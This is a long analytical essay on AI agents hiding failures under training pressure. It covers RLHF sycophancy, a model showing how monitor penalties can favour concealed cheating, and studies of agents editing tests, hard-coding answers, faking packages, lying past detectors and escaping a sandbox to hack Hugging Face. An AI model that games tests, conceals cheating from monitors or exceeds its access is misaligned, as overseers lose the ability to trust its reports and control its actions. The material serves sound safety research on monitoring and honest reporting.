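*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the honesty of the same assistants' reports in 3,600 scenarios, controlling what they knew about the cheapest product. When the assistants weren't told whether the product had the feature the customer wanted, they admitted not knowing in 62.3% of cases before RLHF and 9.7% after. Claims that it had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the assistants were told that the feature was missing, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

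The probabilities the assistant gave when asked separately had not deteriorated in the same way, so it does not seem to have become confused about the products. But its claims to customers no longer followed those probabilities closely. It also made more true but misleading statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning the risks. These statements did nearly twice as much harm to customers' decisions after RLHF as before.

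The fall in admissions matches the prediction about r, though the ratings came from simulated customers who wanted to hear good news. Raters who valued an honest "I don't know" might have produced the opposite result. The experiment tests the prediction about hard tasks less well, because no answer could give the product a feature it lacked. A proper test has to vary whether the agent can succeed.

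### Where a trained policy differs from a person

Training can lead a model to hide problems without any intent to, unlike a teacher who alters an answer sheet. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens with answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of each answer by an amount that grows with its reward. If every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correcting one, and training has a strength of 1, the odds of agreement rise about 2.7 times. A policy that agreed 20% of the time would then agree 40% of the time. At a strength of 3, it would agree 83% of the time. A policy that started at 1% would reach 3% at the lower strength and 17% at the higher, and one that never agreed before training would still never agree.

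Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a separate model draft several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of drafts increased, the chosen answers agreed with the mistake more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on prompts where correction had.

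Their formula also supports the prediction that hiding spreads most easily when the policy already does it often, but the experiment did not vary the starting rate. A dislike of cheating presumably held back many Chicago teachers. The closest thing a policy has is a tendency learned in earlier training, and training that rewards hiding weakens any such tendency. An announced penalty can deter a person before it is applied to anyone, but in this mechanism a penalty works only by lowering the reward of answers the policy actually gives. Wang and colleagues point out that capable models can reason about how developers evaluate them, so some may come to anticipate penalties too.

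Training also tries far more variants than a person could. A police commander can't test 100 versions of the same report on the chief. Suppose each draft has a 1% chance of hiding a failure, and drafts that do so always score highest. A policy that writes a single draft then hides failures 1% of the time, and choosing the best of 100 drafts raises that to 63%.

Strong selection can reverse the effect of weak selection. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while one in 100 agreeing answers scores 10 and the rest score 0. Agreeing answers score lower on average, and weak selection, at a strength of 0.1, makes them less common. At a strength of 1, the rare high-scoring answers outweigh the rest, and agreement becomes much more common. A developer who checked only average scores, or only an early stage of training, would wrongly expect agreement to decrease.

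However, developers can inspect and change the setting in ways that no education ministry can. They can give the same model the same task under two rewards, compare scores before training starts, or collect the rating later. The *Rufus-Air* developers noticed that answers were getting longer without becoming more useful, so they subtracted points for length. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty for agreement that would stop training from making the model agree more.

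Such repairs depend on recognising the fault. Shapira and colleagues' deduction needs a detector for agreement, which could miss a policy that learns to endorse mistakes through selective framing. Methods that read a model's internal activity can also miss the fault. Wen and colleagues tested one that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on programs that ordinary RLHF had made misleading.

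## Penalising the cheating that a monitor catches

When developers find a policy cheating during training, the obvious response is to penalise the cheating. They set up a *monitor*, often a second model that reads the agent's actions or reasoning, and withhold the reward from any attempt in which it finds cheating. This should help, since detection reduced hiding in the human cases when a loss followed, but an agent usually has several ways to cheat, and a monitor catches some of them more often than others.

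In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) compares the result to drug resistance. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply. A penalty likewise removes the cheats that the monitor catches, while the others keep earning the reward. The comparison may understate the problem. Mutations arise whether or not they help the bacteria, but training pushes a policy towards whatever earns more, so it can create a cheat that the monitor misses as well as spread an existing one.

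### Four actions and their payoffs

In Hochberg's model, an agent faces a series of tasks, some of which have no honest solution. On each task the agent works honestly, cheats overtly, cheats in a concealed way, or reports that the task has no solution. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might cheat overtly by rewriting the tests so that any code passes.

Both kinds of cheating count as hiding the problem in the sense used so far, because the tests pass but the code still doesn't work. "Concealed" cheating is just the kind that the monitor catches less often, for whatever reason.

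Solving a task earns 1, and so does a faked solution unless the monitor catches it. With the penalty in place, the four actions pay:

- honest work: (1 − w)(1 − e), where e is the cost of the work and w is the probability, in the agent's estimate, that the task has no solution
- overt cheating: 1 − d_O − k, where d_O is the chance that the monitor catches it and k is the cost of any attempt to cheat
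- concealed cheating: 1 − d_K − c − k, where d_K is a lower chance of detection and c is the extra cost of concealment
- a report: 0, unless the developer decides to pay for it.

The payoff of concealed cheating is u_K. The costs are in units of reward and matter only if training accounts for them, for example through a penalty for long answers. Unlike in the simple model, the agent gives up on an unsolvable task at no cost, so it incurs e only when the work succeeds.

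### When the penalty favours concealment

Concealed cheating pays more than overt cheating when 1 − d_K − c − k is greater than 1 − d_O − k. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

d_O − d_K > c.

Training therefore favours concealment whenever the extra chance of escaping detection is worth more than the cost of concealing. On an unsolvable task the alternative is to give up and earn nothing, so the penalty ends concealed cheating only if u_K is below zero, which means

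d_K > 1 − c − k.

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of overt cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, c and k are both 0.05, and honest work lowers the payoff by 0.3. Before the penalty, the payoff is 0.95 for overt cheating, 0.90 for concealed cheating and 0.70 for honest work on a solvable task, so training favours overt cheating on every task. The penalty cuts the payoff for overt cheating to 0.05, but for concealed cheating only to 0.60. Honest work is now the best choice on tasks that the agent is sure it can solve. On tasks that it is sure it can't solve, concealed cheating wins, and will until the monitor catches more than 90% of it. Cohen and colleagues reported a similar shift among American firms after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

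Most tasks fall somewhere between those extremes. Honest work pays 0.70 × (1 − w), while concealed cheating pays 0.60 whatever the agent believes. The two are equal at

w₁ = 1 − u_K/(1 − e) = 1 − 0.60/0.70,

or about 0.14. The penalty restores honest work below that level of doubt and produces concealed cheating above it. This is a low threshold. Take 100 tasks that look alike to the agent, of which 80 have a solution. Honest work would earn 80 × 0.70 = 56 on them and concealed cheating 60, so training favours cheating on all 100, including the 80 that the agent could have solved. If the agent had to do the work before finding out whether a task was solvable, as in the simple model, the threshold would be lower still, at 0.10.

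Tasks that take a lot of effort are at risk even when the agent has no doubts. If the effort of honest work subtracts 0.45 from the reward, the net reward is at most 0.55, and concealed cheating yields more on every task.

Applying the penalty leniently makes matters worse. If the developer withholds the reward for only half of detections, overt cheating is worth 0.50, honest work 0.70 and concealed cheating 0.75. Training then favours concealment even on tasks that the agent can reliably solve. The same happens in this example whenever the developer penalises between about 8% and 67% of detections.

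### Why the penalty can seem to work at first

Concealed cheating is usually rare when the penalty is introduced, because overt cheating had the higher payoff until then. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds between two behaviours by about 2.7 for every point of difference in payoff. With the penalty in place, concealed cheating has a payoff 0.55 higher than overt cheating, so its odds relative to overt cheating grow by a factor of about 1.7 each round. If it starts out 100 times rarer, it overtakes overt cheating in the ninth round, and if it starts out 10,000 times rarer, in the seventeenth. Until then, the monitor can catch less and less cheating while honest work recovers on solvable tasks, which gives the developer good reason to think the penalty is working.

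Hochberg also simulated small neural networks, in which a rare behaviour spreads more slowly because the network seldom tries it. With the simplest training method, concealed cheating took a median of 250 updates to take over when it started at 1% of actions, and 18,450 when it started at 0.1%. In 7 of 20 runs at the lower rate, it had not taken over after 20,000 updates. A penalty can therefore work in practice because training stops before concealment spreads, even though concealment would earn more reward.

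Some of the simulated agents had no information about which tasks were solvable. When 30% of the tasks had no solution, these agents first became honest on nearly every task, but much later concealed cheating replaced the honest work. A developer who tested them in between would have found real honesty.

### Larger fines and more monitors

If the developer only withholds the reward, an agent caught cheating is no worse off than one that gave up, apart from the small costs of cheating. Adding a fine F lowers the payoff of concealed cheating to 0.60 − 0.30F in the example, which falls to zero, the payoff of giving up, when the fine is twice the reward. If the monitor also flags 5% of honest episodes, an agent that gives up risks being fined too, and the fine has to be 2.4 times the reward. The developer has to choose the fine without knowing d_K, because they can't tell from the monitor's flags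 how much cheating it misses. If the monitor flags concealed cheating no more often than honest work, no fine is large enough to make giving up the better option.

Some training methods also cancel out the size of a penalty. The widely used GRPO has the policy attempt each task several times, then rescales the rewards within that group of attempts. If three attempts earn 1 and one earns −1, the rescaled rewards are 0.58 and −1.73. If the bad attempt earns −8 instead, they are still 0.58 and −1.73. *TAP* (2026) tested this with agents that could check for danger before acting, and multiplied the negative rewards by 4 or 8. Most episodes in the risky setting still ended in a violation, and the agents rarely checked first. Those agents were careless rather than dishonest, but the same arithmetic applies to a penalty for cheating.

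The economists Gans and Holden are more hopeful about penalties. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026), they point out that a company can impose only limited penalties on its staff, who have limited wealth and can quit, while an AI developer writes the agent's objective and can make the penalty as large as it likes. In their model, rare audits with severe penalties deter every agent if some evidence survives concealment and the agent can't find out beforehand whether an audit is coming. If an agent can cheat, erase the evidence and still come out ahead, no penalty or frequency of audits will deter every agent.

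Hochberg treats d_K as fixed, but Gans and Holden let the agent choose how much effort to put into concealment. Stronger auditing then deters some cheating but leads the agent to hide the rest better, so the share of the remaining cheating that the auditor catches can fall. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, goes further, arguing that more training can make an agent better at escaping the monitor, and so less safe. On that view, a better monitor helps only for a while. It may meet Hochberg's requirement that d_K exceed 1 − c − k at the start of training but no longer meet it by the end.

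Several monitors together catch more cheating than one does. If each independently catches 30% of concealed cheating, three catch about 66%, which lowers u_K to about 0.24 and raises the threshold w₁ from 0.14 to about 0.65. Seven would catch 92%, enough to make concealed cheating unprofitable even on unsolvable tasks. But monitors built from similar models tend to miss the same things. If a fifth of concealed cheating is invisible to all of them, adding more monitors cannot raise the share caught above 80%.

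### Removing the reward or paying for honest reports

Hochberg compares the penalty with two other responses. Developers can fix whatever let cheating earn the reward, such as by making the test files read-only and scoring solutions on tests the agent never sees. They can also keep the penalty and reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task has no solution. In the table, a report earns a reward of 0.80, but the developer checks 29% of reports and gives no reward for those it finds to be false.

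| Action | No response | Penalty only | Reward for cheating removed | Penalty and paid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Honest work, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overt cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Report, solvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Report, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

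Once cheating earns no reward, hiding it from the monitor gives the agent no advantage at any level of doubt. Outside marking worked in much the same way in New York's schools. But developers can only repair the flaws they find. If they rely on a monitor to find them, the flaws it misses remain, and the repairs then favour cheating that the monitor can't see. Attempts to cheat also fade slowly where the agent loses little by trying.

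In the simple model, the developer gives an honest report a reward of r. This reward must exceed u_K, here 0.60, or concealed cheating will still earn more on unsolvable tasks. But a reward that large gives the agent an incentive to report tasks it could have solved, so the developer has to check reports. With checking, a report earns r[1 − σ(1 − w)], where σ is the share of reports checked.

The agent's best option depends heavily on the share of reports the developer checks. With r at 0.80 and 29% of reports checked, the agent switches from honest work to reporting at exactly the level of doubt where it would otherwise have switched to concealed cheating, and concealed cheating is never the best option. If the developer checks 50%, an honest but mistaken report becomes riskier, and concealed cheating is the best option on tasks with w between 0.14 and 0.50. If the developer checks less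 than 12.5%, the agent does better by reporting every task as unsolvable, including those it knows it can solve. The ideal share depends on u_K, so to set it the developer would need to know how often the monitor misses concealed cheating. Even at the ideal share, the agent reports every task with w above 0.14, and most tasks just above that level are solvable.

In Hochberg's simulations of a single network that handled all tasks, the reward for reporting worked better when it was introduced before the penalty. When the developer introduced them together, 50 of 100 runs were still cheating in a concealed way on unsolvable tasks long afterwards. With Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights, all 50 runs were still doing so. This is probably because most tasks were solvable, and on those a report earned less reward than honest work. Training on them made the network less likely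 to report anything, so it rarely tried reporting on the tasks where that would have earned more. When the reward was in place before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended with honest reports.

Hochberg cites OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) for the company's policy of leaving rewards unchanged on samples that its misalignment monitors flag. OpenAI also keeps these samples in the training data, because penalising them might select for cheating that the monitors can't detect. In the example, this policy keeps overt cheating the most rewarded option, at 0.95, but the monitor still catches 90% of it. The policy makes sense if OpenAI uses those detections to find and repair the flaws that let cheating earn a high reward. Without the repairs, the company would still have an accurate count of the cheating, but training would keep reinforcing it.

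### A second monitor kept out of training

A fall in flags could mean that cheating has stopped or that the monitor has begun to miss it. Hochberg proposes telling the two apart with a second, independent monitor that developers don't use to train the policy or to choose between versions of it.

Suppose 30% of tasks have no solution, and the agent knows which they are. Before the penalty, it cheated overtly on every task, and the training monitor flagged 90% of episodes. After the penalty, it cheats only on the unsolvable tasks and conceals it. The training monitor flags 30% of those episodes, or 9% of all episodes. The drop from 90% to 9% overstates the improvement, because the agent still cheats in 30% of episodes. If the second monitor catches 70% of concealed cheating, it flags 21% of all episodes. The 12-point difference between the monitors is (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.3, the second monitor's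 advantage in catching concealed cheating multiplied by the share of episodes that contain it. If the agent had stopped cheating, neither monitor would flag anything.

By Hochberg's formula, a developer would need to examine about 75 episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If only 3% of episodes contained concealed cheating, the developer would need about 750. Running the comparison separately on different groups of tasks could also show where the concealment occurs. The model predicts that the monitors will disagree only on tasks the agent doubts it can solve.

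The comparison assumes that the second monitor differs from the training monitor only in being better at catching concealed cheating. If the second monitor wrongly flags 12% of honest episodes and the training monitor flags none, the same 12-point difference appears even when the agent never cheats. Developers therefore have to measure both monitors' error rates on episodes where they already know whether the agent cheated.

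The monitors can also agree while the cheating continues, if whatever gets past the training monitor gets past the second one too. Hochberg cites an experiment in which models trained against one detector also evaded some detectors not used in their training. An agent can also defeat the comparison by behaving differently when it recognises a test. Charles Ofria met this problem with digital organisms, small self-copying programs, when he tried to eliminate any that copied themselves faster than their parents. They evolved to recognise his test and stop copying themselves during it.

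A real difference between the monitors shows that some cheating is concealed, but the penalty may not have caused the concealment, because some cheating is hard to see from the start.

### Three experiments with penalties

Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalised it when a second model, reading its reasoning, flagged cheating. According to Hochberg's summary, the penalty made the model more capable and better aligned early in training, but after prolonged training it still cheated and no longer revealed its intent in its reasoning. This matches Hochberg's model, which predicts a period of apparent success before concealment spreads. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning and accept some loss of performance, which they called a "monitorability tax".

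The main variable in Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) was the monitor's accuracy. They built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector on a language model's internal activity. They then labelled the rest as if raters preferred lies unless the detector caught them, scoring an uncaught lie 2, the truth 1 and a caught lie −1. They trained a reward model on these labels and used GRPO to train the policy on the reward model's scores.

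At those values, a lie with detection probability d is worth 2(1 − d) − d on average, which is less than the truth is worth once d passes one third. A detector that caught just over a third of lies should therefore have been enough to make policies honest, but they lied in more than 85% of their answers whenever the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. With one detector that caught 57% of lies, the policy lied 93% of the time.

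The likely explanation is that the relevant d_K is the detector's accuracy on the lies that the trained policy tells, not its accuracy on a fixed set of lies. Cundy and Gleave measured accuracy on the lies in their data, but training steered the policies towards lies that the detector missed, and it missed almost all the lies they told. A developer who tests a monitor on known examples of cheating and puts the result into Hochberg's formulas will overestimate how well the penalty will work.

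A better detector did make the policy mostly honest. When the detector caught 95% of lies, the policy lied in only 8% of its answers. Strong regularisation, meaning a large penalty for drifting from the starting model, had the same effect with a weaker detector. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero under a strong penalty and rose to about 90% under a weak one. This fits the idea that regularisation adds a further penalty for unfamiliar behaviour, since the starting model in this case was honest. Deception also stayed below 25% at realistic detector accuracy when Cundy and Gleave used DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers, so the policy never tries out new lies to find which ones pass.

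The honest results may not be robust. Cundy and Gleave suspect that, with an accurate detector, the reward model had too few examples of successful lies to learn that they were rewarded. A more powerful reward model generally led to more deception at the same detector accuracy. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, so keeping them honest could require a more accurate detector. For developers who train with lie detectors anyway, Cundy and Gleave recommend catching more than 90% of lies, keeping the regularisation strong and keeping a separate monitor out of training to check for evasion.

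In an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), penalising cheating with a classifier during training prevented both the cheating and its spread to other tasks, according to Hochberg's account. The researchers gave models information about ways to cheat and trained them in coding environments that the AI company Anthropic had used for its own model, Claude. Without the penalty, the models learned to cheat and then misbehaved on other tasks too. When asked to write a tool for detecting reward hacking, the main model tried to sabotage it in 12% of trials.

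The cheats in that experiment were blatant and easy to detect, so d_O was presumably close to 1. The result is still consistent with Hochberg's model, in which a penalty removes overt cheating and restores honest work on tasks that the agent expects to solve. Concealed cheats may have been too rare for training to find, or may have earned too little reward. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it is evidence against any general rule that penalties only teach agents to hide their cheating. Safety training on chat-like prompts worked less well, leaving models that behaved well in chats but remained misaligned when they acted as agents.

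### 266 runs with stronger and weaker penalties

Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for writing code that passed one visible test, withheld other tests, and penalised the models according to the score of a *probe*, a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. They varied the strength of both the penalty and the regularisation. When both were strong enough, the models wrote honest solutions, but when either was weaker, some runs produced models that deceived without alerting the probe.

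Hochberg reanalysed 266 of the published runs, on two models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. For each run he calculated the gap between the share of solutions that passed the visible test and the share that passed every test. If 90% pass the visible test and 50% pass every test, the gap is 40 percentage points. The table also includes 29 runs with no penalty.

| Strength of penalty | Runs | Gap above 10 points | Gap above 30 points |
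|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 76% | 72% |
| 1 | 86 | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 90 | 59% | 34% |
| 10 | 90 | 43% | 14% |

Large gaps were less common under stronger penalties, so on this evidence penalising harder did not increase hiding overall. A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, because the gap also shrinks when solutions fail the visible test as well as the rest. It also counts honest mistakes that pass the visible test. But the fall from 72% to 14% is too large to dismiss, and it agrees with Taufeeque and colleagues' own finding that strong penalties combined with strong regularisation produced honesty.

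The reanalysis gives less reason to trust a low probe score. Of the 266 runs, 119 ended with an average score of 0.1 or less, which a developer might read as a sign of honesty, but 75 of these had gaps above 10 points. Hochberg then checked how the same probe scored the same answers when the original, untrained model read them. This flagged 52 of the 119 runs, including 42 with large gaps. Of the 67 runs that passed both checks, 33 still had gaps above 10 points, and all 33 had weak regularisation.

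These proportions depend partly on the cut-off of 0.1. For most combinations of model and probe, the most strongly regularised runs scored above it despite having small gaps, so the screening rejected many good runs along with the bad ones. The additional tests, which checked whether the code worked, exposed the failures among the low-scoring runs. Using the same probe twice also differs from Hochberg's proposed comparison with a second monitor, since both scores can have the same blind spots.

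### What nobody has measured

The experiments fit the model loosely. Accurate monitors and strong regularisation favoured honesty, and long training against a weaker monitor favoured concealment, as the payoffs imply. But other explanations could also account for this pattern. None of the experiments measured the quantities in Hochberg's conditions, and nobody has estimated c or k for a language model or compared d_O with d_K for the cheats a policy settles on. Taufeeque and colleagues also applied their penalties from the start of training, whereas Hochberg's model describes a penalty that developers add after finding a failure.

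The threshold w₁ is the most distinctive prediction and the least tested. No experiment recorded the agent's estimate of its chance of success, so the claim that penalties restore honesty on some tasks and produce concealment on others rests on theory and Hochberg's own simulations. The claims about paid reports and the share of them that developers should check rest on the same evidence.

To test this directly, researchers could give an agent a mix of solvable and unsolvable tasks, ask it to estimate its chance of success before each one, and afterwards find all the cheating with checks that the agent can't influence. Concealed cheating should become common above some threshold of doubt, and that threshold should move when the monitor changes. In the worked example, raising the share of concealed cheating that the monitor catches from 30% to 50% would raise the threshold from 0.14 to 0.43.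 If concealment were equally common at every level of doubt, even though the agent's estimates were accurate and guided its choices, this part of the model would be wrong.

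## AI agents on tasks they cannot complete

Researchers have already run a rougher test of Hochberg's threshold by giving agents tasks with no honest solution and, in some studies, similar tasks that have one. If agents mainly hide problems they cannot fix, they should cheat far more on the impossible tasks. These experiments involve no further training, so agents receive no reward for passing. Their behaviour reflects their instructions and what earlier training rewarded.

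### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates impossible tasks by corrupting the tests in two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which consists of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which consists of bugs in real software projects. In one problem, the agent has to count the numbers between 10 and 20 that meet certain conditions. The right count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Other tasks contain two tests that require different answers to the same question. The instructions give the written specification priority over the tests and forbid editing the tests, so an agent that passes has cheated.

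GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the contradictory tasks, OpenAI's o3 passed 49% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected result, or a function that counted its own calls so that it could return 4 on the first call and 5 on the second.

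Repeated failure seems to have encouraged cheating. Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each, raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. It also raised honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original tasks.

Poor instructions explain some of the cheating. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in as many as 92% of cases under loose instructions, but in only 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test. The same change lowered o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. The loosest instructions told agents both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so an agent that chose the tests was still following one of its instructions. On SWE-bench, however, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only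 from 66% to 54%, so unclear instructions can't explain most of the cheating there.

### Hard problems and faulty tests

Every altered task in ImpossibleBench is impossible, so its cheating rates on those tasks cannot be compared with rates on solvable ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) provides that comparison. The researchers gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and let them read, run and edit the test files. Nine of the problems were faulty from the start, because their tests accepted only one of several correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. To detect cheating, the researchers held back some tests, tracked edits to the test files, had language models judge the code, and reviewed suspicious cases themselves.

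The table counts an attempt as cheating if the agent hard-coded answers or altered the tests.

| Agent | Cheated on sound problems | Honest but wrong on sound problems | Cheated on faulty problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 of 145 | 31 of 145 | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 of 145 | 51 of 145 | 3 of 9 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 of 145 | 54 of 145 | 2 of 9 |

Together, the agents cheated in 9 of 27 attempts (33%) at the faulty problems and 5 of 435 attempts (about 1%) at the sound ones. The counts are small, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance.

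The honest failures complicate the prediction, though. The agents submitted 136 honest but wrong solutions to sound problems, and 132 of these failed tests that the agents could run themselves. The agents could not find a fix in those attempts either, yet they rarely faked one. Claude Code came closest to faking, with 30 solutions that used shortcuts, such as always returning 0 for large inputs because 0 was usually right.

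Failing at a task is not enough to make these agents cheat, but a faulty test makes cheating more likely. One possible reason is that an agent might still solve a hard problem on another attempt, while a faulty test can reject even a perfect program. Another is that an agent that finds a mistake in a test may see overriding the test as correcting it, in which case "cheating" is too harsh a word.

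Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, ran eight newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, five times on each of nine faulty problems from EvilGenie. The models cheated in 85 of 360 runs (23.6%), but almost never cheated on nine sound problems. The 23.6% overstates the rate for 2026 models in general, because Gomez left out six others that had cheated in fewer than 8% of runs. It is also a rough average, because the rate on individual problems ranged from 1 run in 40 to 31 in 40.

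A separate check that corrected for the faulty tests found that about half of the solutions were correct, so the agents could often do the work but couldn't get credit for it. A faulty test can reduce s, the chance that a fix succeeds, to zero however capable the agent is. Of the 85 cheats, 35 involved changes to the test files. Gomez counted these as cheating even when the agent's program was correct. The other 50 were hard-coded answers, which are harder to excuse as corrections.

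Gabor and colleagues found no significant overall trend in cheating over time, although Anthropic's newer reasoning models cheated less than its earlier ones. They also warn that a fixed set of problems gets easier as models get better, so models may now be cheating on harder tasks instead of cheating less.

### Invented software components

An agent that sets up software usually has to install other packages that the software depends on. Matter (2026), *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a project report from Uppsala University, studies agents that need a package they cannot get, for example because it is on a private company server. The agents can make the software's tests pass only by writing a fake package or changing the tests, so Matter detected fabrication by running the tests on the finished setup, and also read some of the logs.

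When no rule prohibited it, SetupX, a published setup agent running the Qwen3.5-Plus model, fabricated the package in all 16 runs. SetupX and Repo2Run, another published agent, mostly recorded runs with a fabricated package as successes. Repo2Run checked only that the tests would load, and they load even with a fake package.

Matter also removed a component from each of three real projects. Public copies existed, and SetupX found and restored the right component every time. In a fourth project, Matter added a security check that needed an unavailable secret key. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, then invented one and changed the test to match. Four projects are too few to establish a rate, but this agent made the real repair where it could and faked one only after honest methods had failed.

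Ignorance of the rules explained only part of the fabrication. Matter added two sentences to the prompt that forbade stand-in packages and told the agent to report that setup was impossible, but SetupX still fabricated in 15 of 24 runs. In the logs, agents cited the rule and then broke it. One agent noted that the package normally came preinstalled and inferred that it was supposed to supply the package itself, calling this "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

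That could be real confusion, because programmers often write stand-ins for missing parts when they test software. But another agent wrote that it should report the failure and then talked itself out of it in the same reply, so it evidently understood the rule. Matter cautions that written reasoning doesn't necessarily reveal why an agent acts, so these logs can't show how much of the fabrication was confusion.

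Matter's rates measure fabrication, not deception. A passing run counted as cheating even if the agent's closing explanation openly described the stand-in and so would not have misled a reader.

### Repairs that do not last

An agent that keeps an online service running can clear an alert about a backlog of jobs by fixing whatever is blocking the jobs or by deleting them. Either would pass on some benchmarks, where an incident counts as resolved once the alert clears.

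*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' repairs held in 20 incidents built in realistic business software. Ten models made 3,000 attempts, each lasting up to an hour. After an agent finished, a hidden program kept customer traffic running for three minutes. It also restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again, and checked that the agent hadn't damaged data or changed settings it was supposed to leave alone.

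In 782 of the 1,948 failures, the agent's change was in place when the agent declared the work finished but did not survive the restart or the next fault. An evaluator who checked only when the agent finished would have missed all 782 flaws. In 595 attempts at incidents with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair. They declared 549 of these attempts complete, and only 15 passed.

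Much of this was probably error. In 1,638 attempts, the agent took every action in the reference solution, but 340 of those attempts still failed solely because the agent stopped before the system had recovered. Those agents had nothing to hide, because they had made the right repair. They misjudged when they were done, and agents with incomplete repairs could easily have made the same mistake.

The restart check can't distinguish a deliberate stopgap from a repair that the agent expected to last. To look for intent, Fu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra rate how suspicious each attempt's behaviour was. The worst category included knowingly substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting repair. They found cheating attempts by every model, but the judges they compared sometimes agreed poorly. The study therefore gives stronger evidence of how many repairs failed to last than of how many agents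 intended that. All 20 incidents had a working solution, so the study tests hard tasks rather than impossible ones.

### Unsolved tasks in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, asks agents to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. Its makers had suspected that a few tasks might be impossible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

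*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents improvised a message board, and that 93% of the tasks they discussed there were ones no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of all tasks (198 of 898), so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that some model had solved.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by accident. The agent that started the main message board had worked out that its assigned flaw could never reveal the answer, because the program discarded the output that the flaw affected. It then asked other agents for ideas. Many of the agents that later joined the attack were very confident that their own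 tasks were impossible.

Time is a rival explanation. The agents rarely gave up, so those with unsolved tasks presumably worked longest, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to work. An unsolved task therefore gave an agent more time to find the board, not just more reason to use it. The agents also influenced each other. During the attack, over 90% of those active on the board joined in, partly because they were generally inclined to help.

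Most of the agents involved had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but the episode went on longer because they believed the scorer would check how they had got it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's review of earlier training gives more direct evidence about rewards. It found that some training tasks had been impossible by accident. In one, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received the reward. Similar probing grew more common over one of the training runs behind the main model. In the simple model's terms, s was zero and hiding the problem earned the full reward, so training reinforced hiding.

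### A way to stop and report

An agent that can't finish a task needs an alternative to cheating. Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task for human attention, which ended the run. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this option cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Gomez gave some agents a tool for reporting problems, some a written policy against hard-coding answers and editing tests, and some both, to separate the effect of the tool from that of the policy. Matter then tried the same measures on the missing packages, using a simple setup agent built for the purpose.

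| Measure | Gomez, eight models | Matter, Qwen3.5-Plus | Matter, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Policy | 9.7% | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Tool and policy that also forbids stand-in packages | not tested | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

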